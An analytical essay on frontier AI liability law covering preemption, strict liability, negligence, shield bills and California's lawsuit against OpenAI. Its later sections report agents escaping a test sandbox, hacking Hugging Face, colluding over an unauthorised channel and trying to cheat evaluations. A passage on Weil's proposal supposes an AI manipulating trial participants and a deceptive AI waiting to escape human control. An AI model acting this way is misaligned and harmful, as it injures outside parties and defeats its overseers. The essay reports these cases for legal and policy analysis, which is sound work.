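A federal law can override, or preempt, state laws. Congress has passed no such law for frontier AI, though the technology industry and the Trump administration have sought one. Congress rejected a ban on state AI regulation in 2025. Later that year, 36 state attorneys general opposed a second attempt to pass a ban, in the annual defense bill, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*.

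The administration then tried to act without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes its main steps. An executive order of December 11, 2025, created a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard." In July, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override parts of laws such as Colorado's AI Act.

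EPIC, a privacy group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to do this. EPIC is probably right about the order and the policy statement, since preemption generally requires a statute or a regulation authorized by one. Lawsuits and the loss of funding can still pressure a state. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on challenges from xAI and the Justice Department.

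The leading bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. In June, they published a draft that would have preempted state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The House referred the new bill to committee on July 23 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

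As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting rules on developers for catastrophic risks. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, as the laws affected. The bill would replace their fines with much larger ones, of up to $1 million per violation per day. If a violation lasting 290 days saved a developer $145 million, a one-in-two chance of the maximum fine would make the expected fine equal to the savings. The bill would also bring back yearly audits and let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $10 million a day for disobeying.

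The bill also contains an explicit balancing test. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed outside organization to assess whether, with their precautions in place, a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test is easier to pass than the Hand formula. Suppose a model brings $100 billion of benefits and $90 billion of expected harm, and a $1 billion precaution would remove $80 billion of that harm. The model would pass the bill's test without the precaution, even though leaving it out would be plainly negligent.

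Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, and Trahan is rewriting the bill. The summary her office published on November 19 proposes "floor preemption", under which states could keep laws that are more protective than the federal one. Someone would have to decide which laws qualify. New York's law, for example, has a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is stricter than California's, but no protections for whistleblowers. California's law, SB 53, remains in force for now.

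## Strict liability, negligence or a shield for AI developers

Fines under the frontier AI laws go to the state, so anyone injured by an AI model has to sue the developer for compensation. According to Ramakrishnan, negligence is the only legal basis that clearly applies. Scholars and lawmakers disagree about whether to keep that threshold. One proposal would lower it to strict liability for the most dangerous models. Another would keep negligence but make it easier to prove, and several bills would raise the threshold for developers that meet certain conditions.

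### Weil's case for strict liability

Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that the law should treat frontier AI development like blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. He thinks courts ask too narrow a question in negligence suits. When a driver hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, not whether the trip was worth the risk. Similarly, if OpenAI runs all the standard tests before releasing a model, and a criminal gets around the safeguards and uses it for a massive scam, OpenAI would probably owe nothing. That may be true even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

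Nobody has solved AI safety, so a developer can follow every best practice and still release a dangerous model. Sometimes the right precaution is to delay the release. Suppose releasing a model now would earn a company $2 billion more than releasing it in six months, but would cause $3 billion of expected harm that only six months of further research could prevent. If a court considers only whether the company used the safeguards available at the time, a company that used them owes nothing and has reason to release the model now. Under strict liability, the company would wait, because it would have to pay for the harm and releasing now would leave it $1 billion worse off.

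Strict liability also leaves the decision with the people who know most about the model. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) doubts that regulators could write rules that would make frontier AI safe, short of banning models above a certain level of ability. Weil therefore rejects the view of van der Merwe and colleagues that lawsuits should mainly fill gaps until regulation arrives.

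Weil accepts that liability has limits. Nobody could sue an AI developer for election interference, or for publishing research that helps rivals catch up and leads everyone to rush. Governments are often immune from suits, and developers might move to places with weaker laws. Safety research benefits the whole industry, so a company will do too little of it even if it has to pay for its own accidents. Weil suggests supporting this research with prizes and public funding.

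### Punitive damages for near misses

Strict liability does not address the judgment-proof problem, in which a developer cannot pay for all the harm it causes, and nobody could sue after human extinction. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes that courts make developers pay for such risks before a catastrophe happens, through punitive damages awarded on top of compensation for victims' losses. A court would award them when a small accident revealed that the developer had risked one too large for any company or insurer to pay for.

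In one of Weil's examples, a company has an AI system run a drug trial. The system can't recruit enough participants honestly, so it manipulates people into joining, and some suffer terrible side effects. Their injuries are small compared with the harm a deceptive system could do if it behaved well until it had a chance to escape human control, so the court would increase the damages to account for that larger risk.

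Punitive damages for near misses work only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, and a developer and its insurers could pay at most $10 billion. If there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, courts can award $10 billion for each near miss and cover the whole expected harm. If there are only ten, each award would have to be $1 trillion. The developer and its insurers could pay only $10 billion of each award, which would cover 1% of the harm. Weil uses the same two ratios and concedes that with only ten near misses per catastrophe, punitive damages probably would not deter the worst risks.

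The legal obstacles are serious. Weil explains in the summary *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* that punitive damages currently require malice or recklessness, and that no precedent bases them on harm that never happened. Weil therefore thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to adopt the idea. The Constitution may also limit such awards. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would be lawful. If the drug-trial victims won $20 million in ordinary damages, a $10 billion punitive award would be 500 times that amount. The Court has sometimes let juries consider the harm that a defendant's conduct could have caused, but never on this scale.

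A court would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, which researchers can't yet do reliably. And developers might train away the small failures without reducing the large risk. When a reader raised a similar worry, Weil replied that the formula should give heavy weight to how closely the small harm is linked to the large one. That is the right principle, but nobody knows how to measure that link. As a backstop, Weil would require developers to carry liability insurance, with coverage that rises with the dangerous abilities of their models.

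### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, published a strict-liability bill that any state could adopt. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It would make the developer pay for catastrophic harm however careful it had been. Harm is catastrophic if it includes any of these:

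- the deaths of at least 100 people;
- substantial physical injury or illness to at least 500 people;
- more than $1 billion of property damage;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid.

The deaths and injuries can come from separate incidents over any 12 months, across all of a developer's models. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users might reach 100 deaths through separate suicides or poisonings. But the institute's summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), uses the example of a model that helps someone develop a bioweapon.

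A developer that publishes a model's weights would be strictly liable for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm caused within five years of release by the model or by models other people derive from it. Since a developer can't recall published weights, it would have to consider before release what other people might do with them over the next five years. This would probably discourage companies from publishing their most capable models. By the end of the five years, most attackers would have better models to use.

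If several frontier developers contributed to a model, a victim could collect the full sum from any of them. Cloud providers, universities, ordinary users and businesses that merely use or resell the model would owe nothing under the bill. Contracts that make customers cover the developer's liability would be void. A developer could not defend itself by saying that the model acted on its own. California already bars that defense under a 2025 law, AB 316, which Ramakrishnan cites.

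The state attorney general could seek civil penalties of up to $5 million per violation, with no cap if the harm involved critical infrastructure. Oddly, a blackout that killed nobody could bring an unlimited penalty, while a pandemic that killed 10,000 people might bring only $5 million per violation. For the pandemic, most of the deterrence would have to come from victims' claims. But the bill does not require insurance or provide for punitive damages, so it leaves the judgment-proof problem unsolved.

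The Future of Life Institute's main argument for strict liability is that victims can't prove negligence when the evidence is inside the developer's offices. For smaller harms, it offers a companion bill under which states would classify frontier models as products, so claimants could sue over defects under product liability law (Future of Life Institute, 2026).

Both bills depend on states keeping their power to legislate. While Congress was considering a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, Weil (2025) warned in *The Case for AI Liability* that the moratorium could leave a "regulatory vacuum".

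### Is AI development abnormally dangerous?

A court could impose strict liability without a new law if it decided that AI development was abnormally dangerous. No court appears to have ruled on this. Henson thinks the doctrine fits because AI developers admit that they don't know what their technology can do. But an uncertain risk is not necessarily a high one, and developers engage in several different activities. The table applies the six factors in the Restatement (Second) of Torts to three of these activities.

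| Factor | Training a model | Using it inside the company | Releasing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm | Low if the model stays contained | Higher, because agents can reach outside systems | Depends on the users |
| Severity of harm | Great only if the model escapes or someone steals it | Potentially great | Potentially great |
| Risk left after reasonable care | Small with good security | Uncertain | Considerable, especially for published weights |
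| Is the activity uncommon? | Yes | Yes, for the most capable models | Building such models is uncommon, but using AI is not |
| Is the place unsuitable? | Rarely matters | Rarely matters | Rarely matters |
| Value to the community | High, but mostly later | High, but mostly later | High, which weighs against strict liability |

The third Restatement drops the last two factors, which makes strict liability somewhat easier to argue for.

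Developers' internal use of their own models is the best candidate for strict liability. The developer chooses the task, controls the computers and has no customer to blame, and few other companies have models as capable. Porcaro (2026) argued in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* for applying strict liability for ultrahazardous activities to AI testing, among other uses. This followed a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems, and OpenAI took nearly a week to realize that it was responsible. Around the same time, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that a model had tried to breach the institute's own test systems to find the answers to an impossible task.

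But the July break-in is weaker evidence than it looks. Porcaro, who teaches at Duke Law School, writes that OpenAI tested the model with few safeguards. If so, the incident shows the danger of careless testing, but the doctrine requires a serious danger that remains after reasonable care. The doctrine also normally requires a risk of physical harm, and the known losses in July were benchmark answers. Porcaro concedes that courts would have to stretch the doctrine to cover stolen data.

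For released models, the main obstacle is that courts seldom hold sellers strictly liable for what buyers do. Ramakrishnan cites *Burkett v. Freedom Arms*, a 1985 Oregon decision that requires the danger to be "inherent in the activity itself". By that test, selling a gun is not abnormally dangerous, because the danger comes from the person who misuses it. If sellers were strictly liable, lawful customers would pay for other people's crimes through higher prices. Courts restrict even negligence suits against sellers. A car dealer, for instance, has no duty to check that a customer has a driver's license.

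The comparison with a gun seller fits models with published weights better than hosted models. A gun seller is not present when the customer fires the gun. A hosted model runs on computers that the developer owns or rents, and the developer can monitor requests and cut off a suspicious user. Hosting a model is closer to operating a dangerous machine for a customer than to selling one, and a court might treat it differently.

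The common-usage factor creates a separate difficulty. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, but an activity can be common even if few companies carry it out. An official comment to the third Restatement gives the example of electricity, which one company may supply through wires to nearly every building in a town. A developer could argue that its chatbot is just as much a part of daily life.

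Dangerous abilities are also spreading. In April 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicted that open models from China would match his company's newest model at hacking within a year and a half. If he is right, the first company to build such a model might face strict liability, but the hundredth would not, even though a hundred such models are more dangerous than one. Shavell objects to this result in the rule for cars and other common activities. A legislature can avoid it by naming the activity in a statute, as the model bill does.

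Ramakrishnan doubts that strict liability should apply to AI developers. Once attackers have powerful hacking tools, releasing another model may help defenders more than criminals, and strict liability ignores that benefit. It is also unclear which abilities strict liability should cover. Designing a new pathogen is an obvious choice, unlike sending emails quickly. Finding flaws in computer code lies somewhere between, and its danger depends on how complex the code is and how much the model can do unaided. Ramakrishnan thinks courts would have to weigh risks and benefits to draw the line, as they already do under negligence law.

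### The value of answering questions

Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that it ignores external benefits. In his example, a developer must decide how freely its model should answer questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. Most people who ask want to avoid an accident, but a few may use the answer to harm themselves. If the developer has to pay whenever that happens, it will train the model to refuse far too often.

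Suppose each answer is worth $3 to the people it helps and earns the developer 10 cents. One answer in 10 million leads to a death, which at $10 million per life is an expected cost of $1 per answer. Society gains a net $2.10 per answer. Under strict liability, the developer loses 90 cents per answer, so it stops the model from answering. Under negligence, it keeps its 10 cents as long as a court would agree that answering was reasonable.

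Shavell and Weil would subsidize such benefits, but Ramakrishnan's reply about general subsidies applies here. A developer that received $1 billion from the government would still lose 90 cents on each dosage answer. Only a payment of more than 90 cents per answer would help, and Ramakrishnan doubts that a legislature will create a subsidy that precise.

A developer could also raise its prices, as Weil expects. A customer who values an answer at $3 should be willing to pay an extra dollar for it. This works for a hospital buying a diagnostic tool, but less well for a free chatbot, or when the person who benefits is a child whose parent asked the question. It also works badly when one subscription covers thousands of functions, because dropping the riskiest ones is cheaper than charging everybody more.

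Ramakrishnan's objection is therefore convincing for everyday functions, but much weaker for detailed help with biological weapons, which few lawful users need. The model bill is aimed at harms such as biological weapons attacks, but its 12-month count could also include harms from everyday functions. At one death per 10 million answers, a model that answered a billion dosage questions a year would cause about 100 deaths, and its developer would then be strictly liable for all of them.

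Ramakrishnan also rejects Weil's claim that a developer that took every available precaution can't be held liable for negligence. A court can find that releasing the model at all was careless, as some courts have done with drugs. He found no AI case in which a developer argued that its model's behavior was impossible to predict or prevent. Each argued instead that it had taken reasonable precautions. This evidence is limited, because the first suits mostly concern chatbots that allegedly encouraged suicide or delusions, a danger developers already knew about. A company whose model failed in an entirely new way might well argue that it couldn't have predicted or prevented the failure, and nobody knows whether that defense would succeed.

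### Making negligence easier to prove

A grieving family may have a good case but no way to show what a developer did wrong. Few experts could help, and many of those used to work for the large AI companies, may still own shares in them, or need the companies' permission to study their models.

Ramakrishnan proposes a malfunction rule based on *res ipsa loquitur*. Clearly defective behavior by a model would be enough for a jury to find the developer negligent, without expert testimony about the model's testing or training. A stronger version would make the developer prove that it took reasonable care. Behavior would count as a malfunction if it would be a serious crime or deliberate wrong if a person did it, or if it violates a clear expectation of safety. A chatbot that urges a user to commit suicide meets both criteria, while one that suggests a plausible but mistaken diagnosis probably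 meets neither.

The rule addresses much of the Future of Life Institute's complaint about hidden evidence and still lets a careful developer defend itself. It helps victims less in cases of misuse, because a model that follows a criminal's instructions may be working as designed. The victim would then still have to show that the developer should have built better safeguards.

Courts have only begun to address these questions. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued a chatbot company after her teenage son's suicide. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the case and treated the chatbot app as a product, at least for claims about its design. The company and Google agreed to settle that suit and four related ones in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. According to Ramakrishnan, no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or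 a service. Product liability would also not cover harm from models that a company uses only internally, because the company never sells them.

Having to prove fault gives claimants more reason to investigate a developer's conduct. In another case, the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into one week to launch a model a day before a Google release. OpenAI says that it tested the model thoroughly, including for risks to users' mental health. Under strict liability, the family would have had less reason to look into the testing. Ramakrishnan expects claimants to keep investigating even under the malfunction rule, because evidence of serious wrongdoing leads to larger awards.

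Negligence law also rarely covers purely financial losses or emotional distress, and the malfunction rule would not fill these gaps. If a careless developer releases an AI sales agent that defrauds customers, the customers may have no claim against the developer. Ramakrishnan wants courts to recognize a duty to take care not to release agents whose actions would be crimes or deliberate wrongs if people took them.

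### How liability can discourage safety research

Any form of liability can discourage developers from testing their models for dangers. If a test reveals a danger, the developer's records may later help a claimant prove that the model caused the harm and that the company knew about the risk. Makers of toxic chemicals have had the same incentive to avoid testing. Ramakrishnan thinks it is more worrying in AI, because society relies on the developers themselves to find out what their models can do.

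How a developer releases a model raises a similar problem. A hosted service keeps logs that can link an attack to a particular model. With published weights, victims may never find out which model the attacker used, so publishing can reduce the developer's legal exposure even though it is the riskier form of release. A negligence rule partly offsets this advantage, because a jury may find that publishing the weights was careless. Under strict liability, carelessness doesn't matter, so the developer gains more from being hard to trace.

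The punitive damages Weil proposes could make the problem worse, because a developer that reported a near miss might give claimants the evidence for a $10 billion award. The proposal would need heavy penalties for concealment, or protection for companies that disclose near misses, and even then a company might prefer not to look for them.

Ramakrishnan suggests several changes that only legislatures could make. A developer liable for an injury would owe more if it had failed to investigate and disclose the harm, or had not hired independent evaluators. After a catastrophe, the developer's officers and directors could be personally liable if it had not hired such evaluators, or if it had skipped a precaution that a comparable developer used and that might have prevented the disaster. Personal liability is a useful addition because executives who expect the company to go bankrupt could still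 lose their own money.

Ramakrishnan doesn't think these measures would be enough. A company that already expects a ruinous judgment may take bigger risks, hoping to earn enough from its next model to survive. In 2024, in *The Wall Street Journal*, he called tort law the best way to regulate AI and suggested that detailed safety rules might be premature. By 2026 he had concluded that dangerous abilities were emerging and that the law should require developers to investigate risks under independent supervision. He defends negligence as the best liability rule, but not as a substitute for regulation.

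### Ball's safe harbor

A safe harbor protects a company from certain lawsuits if it meets stated conditions. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball, who later advised the White House on AI, proposes one for developers that accept outside supervision.

1. A government commission licenses several private bodies to write safety standards.
2. A developer may choose one of them, which certifies the company as a whole and audits it every year.
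3. While it is certified, nobody can sue the developer for harm that customers cause by misusing its models.
4. The developer loses this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if it stops meeting the standards.
5. The commission can revoke the license of a lax private body, which ends the protection of every company that the body certified.

The safe harbor would raise the liability threshold for misuse from negligence to gross negligence. Harm from a developer's own use of its models would stay under ordinary law, so the safe harbor would not have covered OpenAI's July break-in. Ball would certify companies instead of individual models because developers update their models almost weekly.

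The proposal offers more in return than most liability shields do, since the audits would happen before anyone was hurt. Its weak point is the competition between private bodies. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so a body that lost one as a customer for being too strict could lose a large share of its income. The commission's power to revoke licenses is a real check, but using it would strip several of the country's largest AI companies of their protection at once, so officials might hesitate.

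Ball predicted in an earlier essay, *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, that courts would extend liability to AI developers even if legislatures did nothing. Software companies have long avoided most suits through contracts that disclaim responsibility, but judges have begun to make exceptions. Snap, for example, faced liability over a filter that displayed a user's speed and allegedly encouraged reckless driving. Ball also thinks that liability only weakly discourages catastrophes, because managers tend not to think about such extreme losses. If so, a shield against catastrophic claims would sacrifice little deterrence, but it would also give developers little reason to accept inspections in exchange, so the bargain would depend mainly on their fear of ordinary suits.

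### Shield bills in California, Congress and Illinois

Lawmakers have introduced several bills that would protect developers on various conditions.

| Bill | Protection | What the developer must do | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 (2025) | A defense in suits over injury or property damage | Obtain certification from a state-approved private body | Stalled in the state senate |
| Federal RISE Act (2025) | Immunity for errors when professionals such as doctors use the model | Publish technical documentation and the model's design specification | Not enacted; lapses in January 2027 |
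| Illinois SB 3444 (2026) | Immunity for "critical harms" unless intentional or reckless | Publish a safety protocol and a transparency report | Illinois enacted a different bill |

SB 813 resembled Ball's proposal. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would leave professionals responsible for checking the AI's work. That makes sense when a doctor can recognize a bad answer, but less when the answer draws on knowledge the doctor lacks.

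The Illinois bill favored developers the most. Senator Bill Cunningham introduced it on February 4, 2026, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*. It would have shielded developers from liability for death or serious injury to at least 100 people and more than $1 billion of property damage, including harm from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons made with a model's help. A developer could have met the bill's conditions by agreeing to follow the EU's safety requirements or by signing an agreement with a federal agency, according to BillTrack50. The act would have lapsed if the federal government adopted overlapping rules.

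OpenAI supported the bill. Anthropic opposed it, and a representative told Fortune (2026) that the bill offered a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That overstates the protection, because reckless developers would still have been liable. But the bill required very little of developers in exchange. A developer could have written a weak safety protocol, and nobody would have had to audit it. The bill also didn't set up a fund for victims, whereas Congress did so when it shielded vaccine makers.

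The table shows who would have to pay under each approach when a customer misuses a model. "Careless" here means negligent but not grossly negligent or reckless. The answers assume the victims can prove their case and the developer meets each law's conditions.

| Rule | Careful developer, 50 deaths | Careless developer, 50 deaths | Careful developer, 150 deaths | Careless developer, 150 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
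| Negligence | Victims bear the loss | Developer pays | Victims bear the loss | Developer pays |
| Model bill | Victims bear the loss | Developer pays | Developer pays | Developer pays |
| Ball's safe harbor | Victims bear the loss | Victims bear the loss | Victims bear the loss | Victims bear the loss |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Victims bear the loss | Developer pays | Victims bear the loss | Victims bear the loss |

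Under SB 3444, a careless developer would owe damages for 50 deaths but nothing for 150. This is hard to defend as deterrence, since it removes liability where the harm is greatest. An optional feature of Ball's proposal would do the opposite, weakening or ending the protection once deaths or damage passed a set level. With that feature, the careless developer in the last column could have to pay.

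The Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026) lists no action after February 18, when the bill went to the senate's committee on AI and social media. In July, Governor JB Pritzker instead signed SB 315, which requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, according to JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026). Lawmakers amended SB 315 to clarify that it creates no civil liability, CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reported. The law gives injured people no new right to sue, but it doesn't shield developers either.

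The new law may still affect negligence suits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that it requires large developers to undergo independent audits every year from 2028, which neither California nor New York does. The law also has rules for publishing the auditors' reports. A report that found a developer ignoring its own safety rules would give claimants evidence they could otherwise get only through a long court fight, and a clean report would help the developer show that it had taken reasonable care.

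## California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California is trying to hold a frontier developer responsible under existing law while legislators debate new liability rules. On November 16, 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over a cyberattack that its AI agents carried out in July during an internal test. Because OpenAI was running the agents itself, the case avoids the usual difficulty of suing a company for what its customers do.

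### The July intrusion

OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of experimental models with some of their safeguards reduced. Developers often reduce safeguards for these tests because a model's refusals would hide what it can do. The agents were supposed to stay in a sandbox, an isolated set of computers, but they reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reported that they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI announced it on July 21.

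*Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) summarizes the two main inquiries. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, found that around 1,200 agents had used an unauthorized message board and around 700 had joined the attack. In its own report, published on August 26, OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot" and described agents that tried to cheat on the test, persisted with tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without permission and adopted one another's goals. Slabe adds that the agents hacked at least one other company besides Hugging Face.

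The agents looked for information that would help them cheat and found some, according to the CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face, Other AI Model Loss of Control* (2026). METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how OpenAI scored the test, rather than to steal the answers.

### What the state alleges

The California Attorney General's complaint combines facts that OpenAI accepts with accusations that no court has examined.

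| Claim in the complaint | Support so far |
|---|---|
| Hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI acknowledges the attack, and METR counted about 700 agents |
| OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days later | OpenAI's own account |
| OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing | The state says OpenAI admitted this to its investigators |
| In the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped | Allegation |
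| OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards | Allegation |
| OpenAI obstructed the state's investigation | Allegation, though OpenAI says it has cooperated |

The figure of 80 is hard to interpret without knowing how serious each incident was, because an agent has escaped control whether it opens a forbidden web page or breaks into a company's servers. The state says OpenAI refused to provide those details and answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

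Some of the other incidents were clearly serious. According to the complaint, OpenAI's agents attacked or entered databases of widely used computer code and foreign governments' health databases, and a group of the agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

### Public nuisance and foreseeability

California's Civil Code defines a nuisance broadly, to include anything that injures health or interferes with the comfortable enjoyment of life or property. A nuisance is public if it affects a community or a considerable number of people at once. Courts also require the interference to be substantial and unreasonable, and the defendant must have created or helped create it.

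California argues that OpenAI's way of testing models endangers everyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet, and that people and businesses then have to pay to protect themselves from experiments they had no part in. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight of AI* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the state fears interference with power grids, hospitals and financial institutions.

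Much of the complaint's introduction argues that the July attack was foreseeable. This matters because a company is generally not responsible for an accident that no reasonable person would have expected. A California law bars developers from using the defense that an AI system acted on its own, but it still lets them dispute causation and foreseeability. OpenAI could therefore argue that it had no reason to expect hundreds of agents to cooperate in an attack.

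The state replies that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade and knew that its models could act deceptively and destructively, yet removed their protections and put them in a sandbox with exploitable flaws. The alleged warning signs in the preceding weeks would be the strongest evidence, since they concern this sandbox rather than AI in general. But the state alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" them. Ignoring a known escape would be close to recklessness, while missing one may only be carelessness.

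Of the 80 incidents, only those that OpenAI knew or should have known about before the attack help to show that the attack was foreseeable. Later incidents instead help to prove that the danger continues and that a court should order changes.

Removing safeguards for a test is probably reasonable in itself. The state has a stronger case on containment and monitoring, because a company that deliberately disables one protection has more reason to check the others. Under the Hand formula, the court would compare the cost of a more secure sandbox with the harm it would prevent.

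### The Unfair Competition Law

The Unfair Competition Law forbids business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. Any one of the three is enough.

- An unlawful practice breaks some other law, which the state can then enforce through this one.
- An unfair practice does more harm than its usefulness justifies, under one of the tests that California courts use. Other courts require a link to a policy the legislature has already adopted.
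- A fraudulent practice is one likely to deceive the public. The state does not have to prove that anyone believed the statement or lost money.

The test for unfairness is another balancing test. OpenAI could point to the value of finding out what its models can do before it releases them. Bonta does not deny that value, and told reporters that AI could bring scientific breakthroughs and economic growth. But the state is challenging how OpenAI tests its models, so the court should compare testing in a weak sandbox with testing in a strong one, and largely set aside the total benefits of AI.

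The deception claim is simpler. According to the complaint, OpenAI assured the public that it tested models under strict control and with constant oversight, but learned about its own attack from the victim. Because the promise of constant oversight is specific, it is much easier to check against the company's records than a vague promise to take safety seriously, which would be hard to call false.

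### What the state wants

The state asks the court for several remedies:

- abatement, an order to end the public nuisance;
- an injunction against the unfair practices;
- civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation for each defendant;
- restitution, which returns money to people and organizations that lost it;
- the surrender of profits that OpenAI earned from the practices.

Barmann reports that the suit also seeks damages, but the complaint's title lists only abatement, an injunction, civil penalties and other equitable relief. Equitable relief includes restitution.

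The state would find it hard to prove how much profit OpenAI should surrender, because the company was not selling the experimental models in July. The state would have to show how much OpenAI gained by testing them carelessly, perhaps by launching later products sooner than it otherwise could have.

California is suing the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) gives the penalty per violation. That penalty is tiny for a company of OpenAI's size, so the total depends almost entirely on what the court counts as a violation. The number of people in the last row of the table is invented.

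| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum for one defendant | Maximum for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hugging Face attack as a whole | 1 | $2,500 | $5,000 |
| Each admitted loss of control | 80 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| Each agent that joined the attack | 700 | $1.75 million | $3.5 million |
| Each Californian who saw a misleading safety promise | 1 million | $2.5 billion | $5 billion |

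OpenAI's 2025 revenue averaged $5,000 about every 12 seconds. The maximum in the last row is more than a third of that year's revenue. OpenAI's promises about safety could cost it far more than the attack, which attracted the headlines.

A court could find a very large number of violations. In California's suit against Johnson & Johnson over pelvic mesh implants, the trial judge counted about 275,000, largely by tallying pieces of misleading marketing and packaging, and imposed a $1,250 penalty for each. An appeals court removed some of them in 2022 but upheld penalties of about $302 million. Unlike OpenAI, Johnson & Johnson was selling an implant to the doctors and patients it misled, and many of the patients were physically harmed. A judge may be less willing to count each reader of a blog post about testing as a separate violation. Judges must also consider how serious and deliberate the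 misconduct was and what the defendant can afford.

### Why California did not rely on SB 53

California accuses OpenAI of breaking its own internal policies. A developer can be fined under SB 53 for breaking its own framework, but the complaint's title and opening paragraphs do not cite that law.

The older laws probably suit the state better. SB 53's frameworks deal with catastrophic risks, and the July attack was far from a catastrophe, so OpenAI could argue that a lapse in ordinary computer security did not break its framework. It is also doubtful that OpenAI had to report the attack. Slabe cites a *Lawfare* analysis in which Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena concluded that the new state AI laws arguably did not require a report.

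SB 53's penalty section provides for fines, whereas the nuisance claim could lead to a court order requiring OpenAI to change how it tests its models. If the company saves money every time it tests in a cheap sandbox, such an order is likely to change its behavior more than a single fine would.

SB 53 could still matter indirectly. It shows that California expects frontier developers to manage dangerous models carefully, so a judge who wants the unfairness claim to rest on a policy the legislature adopted could look to it.

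In 2025 Bonta approved OpenAI's corporate restructuring under a binding agreement that required an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a Politico report. He might also be able to use that agreement to claim that OpenAI broke a specific commitment. A nuisance claim is broader because it concerns OpenAI's duties to the public, regardless of what it promised.

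Hugging Face, the main victim, was also unlikely to sue. It worked with OpenAI to repair the damage instead, which Slabe considers rational for a smaller company that depends on the rest of the industry. Nvidia then bought Hugging Face for about $13 billion in September. Private lawsuits deter carelessness only if somebody brings them, and the party with the clearest losses had good commercial reasons not to. In September, a public-interest law nonprofit did sue OpenAI over the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*.

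Other states are using similar laws. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June over ChatGPT. The suit combined claims of public nuisance, negligence, strict liability and deception, and asked for up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Alabama used its consumer-protection laws to subpoena OpenAI in August, after 15 states had demanded records and tighter controls. By November at least eight states were suing the company over harm from its chatbot.

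### OpenAI's response

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said the company had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the organizations affected and strengthened its safeguards. He said it had also created a framework for finding and disclosing cases where agents depart from its instructions or goals.

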